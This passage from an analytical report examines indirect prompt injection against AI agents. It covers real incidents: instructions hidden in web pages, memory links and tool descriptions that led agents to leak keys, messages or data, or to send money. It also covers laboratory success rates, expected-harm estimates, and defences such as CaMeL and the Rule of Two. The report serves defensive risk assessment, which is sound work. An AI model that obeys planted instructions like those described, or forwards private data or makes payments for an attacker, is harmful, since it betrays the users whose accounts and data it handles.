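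Check Point, which sells security software, measures the share of prompts that its own detector flags. In Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, this share rose about fivefold for long prompts between March and May 2026, to nearly 1%, while the share for short ones stayed broadly stable. Check Point takes the rise as a sign of indirect injection, because long prompts often include web pages and documents. That is plausible, but a flagged prompt is not a confirmed attack, and a change in the detector or in Check Point's customers could also have raised the share.

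### Who is attacking

Some of the planted text has a commercial or criminal purpose. Check Point Research describes a Microsoft investigation that found 50 cases of instructions that 31 companies had hidden in "Summarize with AI" links. One click could make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Das and colleagues tested similar memory attacks, but these came from ordinary businesses seeking better recommendations.

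*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, also reported attacks on live websites and listed 22 techniques, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. Unlike EchoLeak or the Cowork leak, these are attempts by real attackers, but finding a page that asks an agent for money doesn't show that any agent sent it.

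The demonstrations by PromptArmor and Khan showed what a capable person could do to a particular product, while the web searches show what people are trying, which is mostly much cruder. The Cline attack falls between the two, since the attacker had no permission and reached real users but did little damage.

### Why incident counts give no success rate

A laboratory tester knows how many attacks failed. For agents in use, the number of published incidents depends on four quantities, and usually none of them is known:

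published incidents = planted texts that agents read × success rate × share noticed × share of those published

Suppose that ten hijackings become public in a year. If victims notice one in ten hijackings and publish one in five of those they notice, there were 500 in total. The success rate would be 0.05% if agents read a million planted texts and 5% if they read 10,000, so it can't be calculated from the number of public incidents alone. A rise in incidents is just as ambiguous, because it could come from more attacks, better attacks, more agents or closer attention.

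Users may notice only a small share of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found that agents often carried out an attack without revealing it in their reply. The Cline theft became obvious only when someone published a package with the stolen key. An attacker who only copied a file might leave nothing for the user to see.

Publication is selective too. PromptArmor, Check Point and Blue41, the company behind the Bunq case, all sell protection for AI systems, and a successful attack is better publicity than a failed one. Companies whose products have flaws have an incentive to keep successful attacks quiet. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists Cline's post-mortem, Khan's post and other accounts under the same incident, but it can't include incidents that nobody reported.

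### Agreement and conflict with laboratory tests

Injected texts from the open web have a low success rate, which fits the results of fixed attack sets, where newer models mostly resist familiar wording. Closed models followed only 0.6% of the texts that Khodayari and colleagues tried. The injections they found were also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them, much as automated attackers keep returning to a few techniques.

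In AgentDojo's first results, weaker models were often harder to hijack because they failed at the attacker's task. But in the web experiment, small models were the easiest to hijack, at a rate of 4.2%. The task probably explains the difference, because a model that only has to write a summary needs little skill to obey a planted instruction.

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, while all of Khan's test attempts on it did. Khan, however, was repeating an attack that already worked, and such attacks also succeeded far more often than average when Dziemian and colleagues reran them. The way the attacker's text reached the agent also mattered. Cline's software pasted the issue title straight into the agent's prompt, so the text arrived with the developer's instructions and not as a tool result. OpenClaw's group chats had the same kind of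 fault.

Laboratory tests also concentrate on goals that are rare on the web. Stealing data is one of the most common injection tasks in benchmarks but accounts for only 13 of the 15,387 injections in the largest scan. The focus is reasonable because one stolen key can do more harm than thousands of nonsense summaries. But testers can't use an average over a benchmark's tasks to predict what an agent will usually meet.

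The hardest conflict to resolve is between the high success rates of adaptive attackers and the small number of known criminal hijackings. Attackers may still have easier ways to steal, few agents may have had access to anything worth stealing, or hijackings may be going unnoticed. Google argues that criminals made little use of these attacks because they were difficult and unreliable, and expects them to grow as agents become more capable and attacks become cheaper. An early sign of this growth came in August 2026, when Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way.

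## How test results should bear on deployment decisions

Before deploying an agent, an organisation needs to know roughly how much harm hijackings would do. Public incidents don't show what fraction of attacks succeed, so the organisation has to get that rate from tests. It then has to estimate for itself how much hostile content the agent will read and how much harm each hijacking would do.

### From a success rate to expected harm

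A first estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = items read × share carrying an attack × attack success rate × loss per hijacking

Suppose the inbox assistant serves a busy department and reads 2,000 items a day. Suppose also that one item in 10,000 contains an attack and that 0.5% of attacks succeed, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. In a year the agent reads 730,000 items, of which 73 contain attacks, so the expected number of hijackings is 73 × 0.005, or about 0.37, which is roughly one every three years. A company with a thousand such agents would expect 365 a year, or one a day.

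The least certain input to the estimate is the share of items that are hostile. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one web page in 100,000, and most of those were not attempts to steal anything. Check Point's detector flagged nearly 1% of long prompts. Neither figure describes an office inbox, but if the true share could be anywhere between them, the estimate for one agent would range from 0.04 to 37 hijackings a year. Searching a sample of the agent's own incoming mail would narrow that range more than another month of adversarial testing.

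The attacker's skill also matters. In the Arena, texts that had already hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 worked again at least half the time, so the table uses a 50% success rate for an attacker who has practised on a private copy of the agent.

| Who sends the 73 hostile items | Success rate | Hijackings a year, one agent | Hijackings a year, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Arena participants, counting only hidden hijackings | 0.5% | 0.37 | 365 |
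| The same people, counting every harmful action | about 2.1% | 1.5 | about 1,500 |
| One practised attacker for every 99 average ones | about 1% | 0.73 | about 730 |
| Practised attackers only | 50% | 37 | 36,500 |

If one attacker in a hundred is practised, the first estimate doubles. The criminals' tools that Underhill describes could make attackers more skilled and increase the share of hostile items, so this year's estimate may be too low for next year.

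Hijackings would also come in bursts, because agents that run the same model in the same software have the same weaknesses. A text that hijacks one will probably hijack many. The company with a thousand agents might see no hijackings for months and then hundreds in an afternoon, after someone sends a working text to every address. It should plan for such a burst as well as for the yearly average.

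### Results for each action and surface

Loss depends on what the hijacked agent is allowed to do. Dziemian and colleagues describe an Arena scenario in which the attacker wanted the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. The table compares this action with two worse ones, using invented success rates and losses and assuming that the three actions are equally common among the 73 hostile items.

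| Action | Success rate | Loss per hijacking | Hijackings a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark an urgent email as read | 2% | $50 | 0.49 | $24 |
| Forward private messages | 0.4% | $20,000 | 0.10 | $1,947 |
| Pay a false invoice | 0.1% | $100,000 | 0.02 | $2,433 |

False payments make up 4% of the hijackings but 55% of the expected loss. Removing the payment tool would more than halve the loss but hardly change the number of hijackings. Training the model until it never marked the wrong email as read would prevent four in five hijackings and save $24. Averaging the three actions would hide this difference, just as the average hid the differences between CAISI's five injection tasks.

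A buyer needs test results for the kind of work the agent will do, preferably from more than one attacker, because an agent's weakest area can differ between tests. Claude Fable 5.1 was weakest in computer use on one of Anthropic's tests and in coding on another.

Test results used in deployment decisions should come from the agent as the organisation will run it, with the same tools, accounts and safeguards. Testing a different setup can overstate the risk. Most attacks that had succeeded against a simple test agent failed when Nguyen and colleagues replayed them in two commercial products. Testing a different setup can also understate the risk. Every model that Zhao and colleagues tested in OpenClaw failed because of how OpenClaw handles group chats.

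OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, defines an agent's "reachable surface" as everything it can read, change or contact, and its "effective blast radius" as the harm still possible once the controls are working. For example, if an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply, the agent can't send anything harmful that way, but it has still read the records and might leak them by another route. The guide recommends testing tools in combination, since access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages are each acceptable alone but together allow a leak.

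### What a result can support

It is best to fix the criteria for release before the test, when nobody yet has a result to defend. For each serious action, the organisation can work out the highest success rate it could accept:

highest acceptable rate = tolerable loss a year ÷ (hostile items a year × loss per hijacking)

If the company will tolerate an expected loss of $1,000 a year from false payments, and about 24 hostile items a year contain a request for one, the limit is 1,000 ÷ (24.3 × 100,000), or 0.04%. The company should compare this limit with the top of the test's confidence interval, because a low point estimate from a small test proves little. By the rule of three, about 7,300 independent attempts would all have to fail to bring the top of the interval down to the limit.

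If the bank enforces a limit, so that a hijacked agent can lose at most $1,000 before someone has to approve more, the acceptable rate rises to about 4%. Then 73 attempts without a success are enough. Restricting what the agent can do therefore also reduces the amount of testing needed. In both cases the attempts have to come from an adaptive attacker, or the result applies only to old attacks.

An agent is ready for release if it stays within its limit for every serious action and still does its ordinary work with the safeguards on. An agent that fails only on payments can be released without the payment tool. Removing a tool is often the least disruptive remedy, since many agents have permissions they rarely need.

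If the job does need the action, a person can approve each use. This suits irreversible actions, such as sending money or disclosing a file. How much it helps depends on whether the person checks each request. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. In Liao and colleagues' tests of Operator, unquestioning approval roughly quadrupled the attacks' success rate. OpenAI's guide recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the reviewer can't tell these from a familiar tool's name.

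A limited trial is appropriate when the test results look good but the other inputs to the decision are guesses. The trial can show how much hostile content arrives, how often the safeguards interrupt real work, and whether people read the approval requests, which staff can check by planting harmless attacks. It is a poor way to measure hijacking. Twenty of the inbox agents would read about 120 hostile items in 30 days, and at a success rate of 0.5% the expected number of hijackings is 0.6. There would be a 55% chance of seeing none, so a month without one is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

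Some uses should not go ahead at all. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". Almost any test result published so far would be a reason to consider refusing to deploy an agent that reads mail from strangers and can move a client's savings without anyone checking.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of an agent and the attacks used at the time. OpenAI's guide calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, access to data, autonomy or a new execution environment. The tests in earlier sections suggest several more reasons for a new review.

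| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| New model, thinking setting or fallback model | Resistance can fall as well as rise, and a fallback model may answer most of the attacked requests |
| New or altered tool | It may add a harmful action or another place to plant text |
| New source of content, or long-term memory | Strangers may be able to write to it |
| Change to a prompt, a safeguard or the agent's software | Text may reach the model under a different label or skip a filter |
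| Many more users or agents | The same success rate produces more hijackings, and the agent becomes a better target |
| New attack technique, or a real incident | The earlier test didn't include it |

Tools can change without any action by the organisation. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. An add-on that offered the agent a "random fact of the day" later changed its own description so that the agent sent the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker's phone number. Approving tools beforehand did not prevent this, because the agent sent the messages with the genuine WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved. OpenAI's guide recommends keeping any newly exposed action switched off until the tool's owner has reviewed it.

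Rerunning a fixed attack set may be enough after a small update, but a new model or a new permission to act calls for the full test, including a fresh attempt by an adaptive attacker.

### Designs that limit the damage

A developer can design the system so that a hijacked agent can do little, rather than trying to make hijacking rarer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They describe six designs that follow this principle to some degree.

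| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Using what a tool returns |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Changing course because of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Passing on free text from the documents |
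| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text, and the model with tools handles the results only as named variables | Planning on the basis of the text itself |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary software then runs | Handling steps that the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's wording once the model has acted on it | Referring back to that wording |

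These patterns suit some applications much better than others. Among the ten applications in the paper, an email and calendar assistant could use three of the patterns, while a software engineering agent could use only the dual model pattern.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. One model sees the user's request and writes a program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this before a tool call. For the inbox summary, the program would fetch the mail, have it summarised and display the result. The stranger's email could falsify the summary, but it couldn't add a step that forwards private messages.

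*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. CaMeL can reduce task completion much more with a weaker model. *AgentSys* (2026) tested it with the older GPT-4o-mini, and the agent completed only 30% of tasks with no attack present. That was half as many as with Spotlighting, which leaves the agent free to plan as it goes.

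Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler. An agent may have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. The inbox assistant has all three, and Meta gives three ways to make a similar agent comply with the rule. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each of these restrictions makes the assistant less useful. Meta concedes that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as background work with nobody there to approve actions.

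The rule is easy to apply but relies on knowing what the agent can reach. Cline's issue-sorting agent would probably have passed, because its stated permissions gave it no access to the publishing keys.

Labels for trusted text can also be wrong. Most of these designs trust whatever the user types, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user may paste in text from a stranger. The designs also don't prevent every kind of tampering. If an agent's plan is to read the refund amount from a document and pay it, the agent will still pay the wrong amount when the document contains a false one.

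Usefulness suffers most when the agent's next step depends on what it reads, as when a user asks it to do whatever the accountant's email requests. Most defences can't support such tasks, according to the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026). *Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a compromise in which one agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to another agent that acts. Developers can allow longer hints, which makes the system more useful but less secure, and the design offers no formal guarantee.

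### How well the designs have stood up to tests

Separating reading from acting can work very well against known attacks. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), researchers collected 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5-mini, then split the work between agents with different tool access. Only two of the attacks (0.31%) still worked, and both failed when the agents also had to pass information to each other in a fixed format. But the attacks predated the defence, and nobody revised them to get past it.

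Researchers have mostly tested designs enforced outside the model on fixed attacks, which Narisetty and colleagues see as a weakness of the whole field. Fixed attacks also made filters and prompt-based defences look strong before *The Attacker Moves Second*. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, software that checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Progent lowered the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically for Progent did no better, at 2.6%. This result is encouraging but limited, because they used one small model and one handwritten attack template.

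INFUSE reported worse results for Progent and a CaMeL-style control, which Nguyen and colleagues adapted to agents whose only tool is a command line. They tested each on five models with 200 combinations of attack and task, and neither clearly lowered the attack success rate. Progent also reduced the completion rate for user tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which they measured it. A likely reason is that a command-line tool can do almost anything, so permission to use it is either too broad to stop an attack or too narrow for the agent to do its work. The researchers say the findings apply only to their adaptations, but a developer who adopts either design still has to test it in the product like any other safeguard.

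### Whether testing can justify deployment

People in this dispute disagree about how to handle the risk that remains after mitigation, but hardly anyone expects to eliminate prompt injection completely. David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection was. In its account of hardening Atlas, OpenAI calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people.

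OpenAI measures the risk, reduces it and keeps responding to it. The company trains its Atlas browser against an automated attacker and has the browser ask the user before making a purchase or sending an email. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it narrow instructions.

There is a good case for deploying agents that fail some of these tests. Companies let employees read email although some of them fall for phishing, because the work is worth more than the expected loss. Testing also helps buyers choose, since models differ greatly. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones, including in attacks that stole login credentials.

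Resistance has also improved. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results in which the rate of successful attacks within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Schneier, a security specialist, comments that preventing injection is "impossible in the general case" but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader objected that the paper behind the impossibility claim is about jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and that a different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart. The objection is fair, but no such model is in general use.

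Two months after Schneier's post, Anthropic published results that showed why the word "specific" mattered. The stronger Shade hijacked the same model, without safeguards, in most coding attempts. Opponents of relying on tests can use this as their main argument, because a success rate applies to a particular attacker and the deployed agent will face others.

Layers of protection don't remove the problem. If a model follows 2% of attacks and a filter misses 20%, only 0.4% should get through both, provided they fail independently. An attacker who searches for text that gets past both will succeed more often.

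David C therefore advises developers to assume that hijacking gives the attacker direct use of the agent's tools and to limit those tools with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. He quotes a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, however well they score.

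Expected harm depends on how often attacks succeed, which tests estimate, and on the loss when they do, which restrictive designs reduce. Where mistakes are minor and reversible, as with sorting mail or drafting a reply, a good test result against an adaptive attacker is enough, and the usefulness lost to a restrictive design would outweigh the harm it prevented. For large, irreversible losses, the advocates of restrictive design have the better argument, because the acceptable success rate is so low that no practical test could confirm it. Even a good test result could be overturned a month later by a better attacker, while a spending limit enforced by the bank would still hold.

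### What official texts ask for

The NCSC's advice follows *TS 104 223*, a set of baseline security requirements for AI systems from the European standards body ETSI. David C groups the steps under four aims. Developers and the people responsible for the risk of injection should understand that it will remain. The design should limit what the system can do. Marking untrusted text can make attacks harder. The operator should log enough to notice trouble, including failed tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several tries to perfect an attack. He also tells buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" injection.

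OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the attacks to consider when building on language models. Narisetty and colleagues report that OWASP also notes that a model used to screen for injections can itself be manipulated by one. OpenAI's guide uses another OWASP entry, "excessive agency", to describe the risk that permitted actions combine into a result nobody authorised.

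In the United States, NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, is still writing its guidance on agents. A draft from 9 November 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), defines terms and classifies attacks and mitigations so that later standards can use the same language. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, and is taking comments until 18 December. In June, NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems, which it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. That is consistent with the case for retesting, but it doesn't show how often to retest.

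Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, found wide agreement among companies and researchers that security worries are holding back the adoption of agents and that existing security practices need adapting. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most frequent requests include standardised evaluation and tighter limits on agents, such as least privilege, rules that software enforces outside the model, and human oversight that increases with the risk.

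The most concrete result should be a set of "control overlays", which adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to specific kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. (An executive order in September required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) NIST's January outline (2026) puts the volume on agents last in the series, which NIST expects to finish in 2027.
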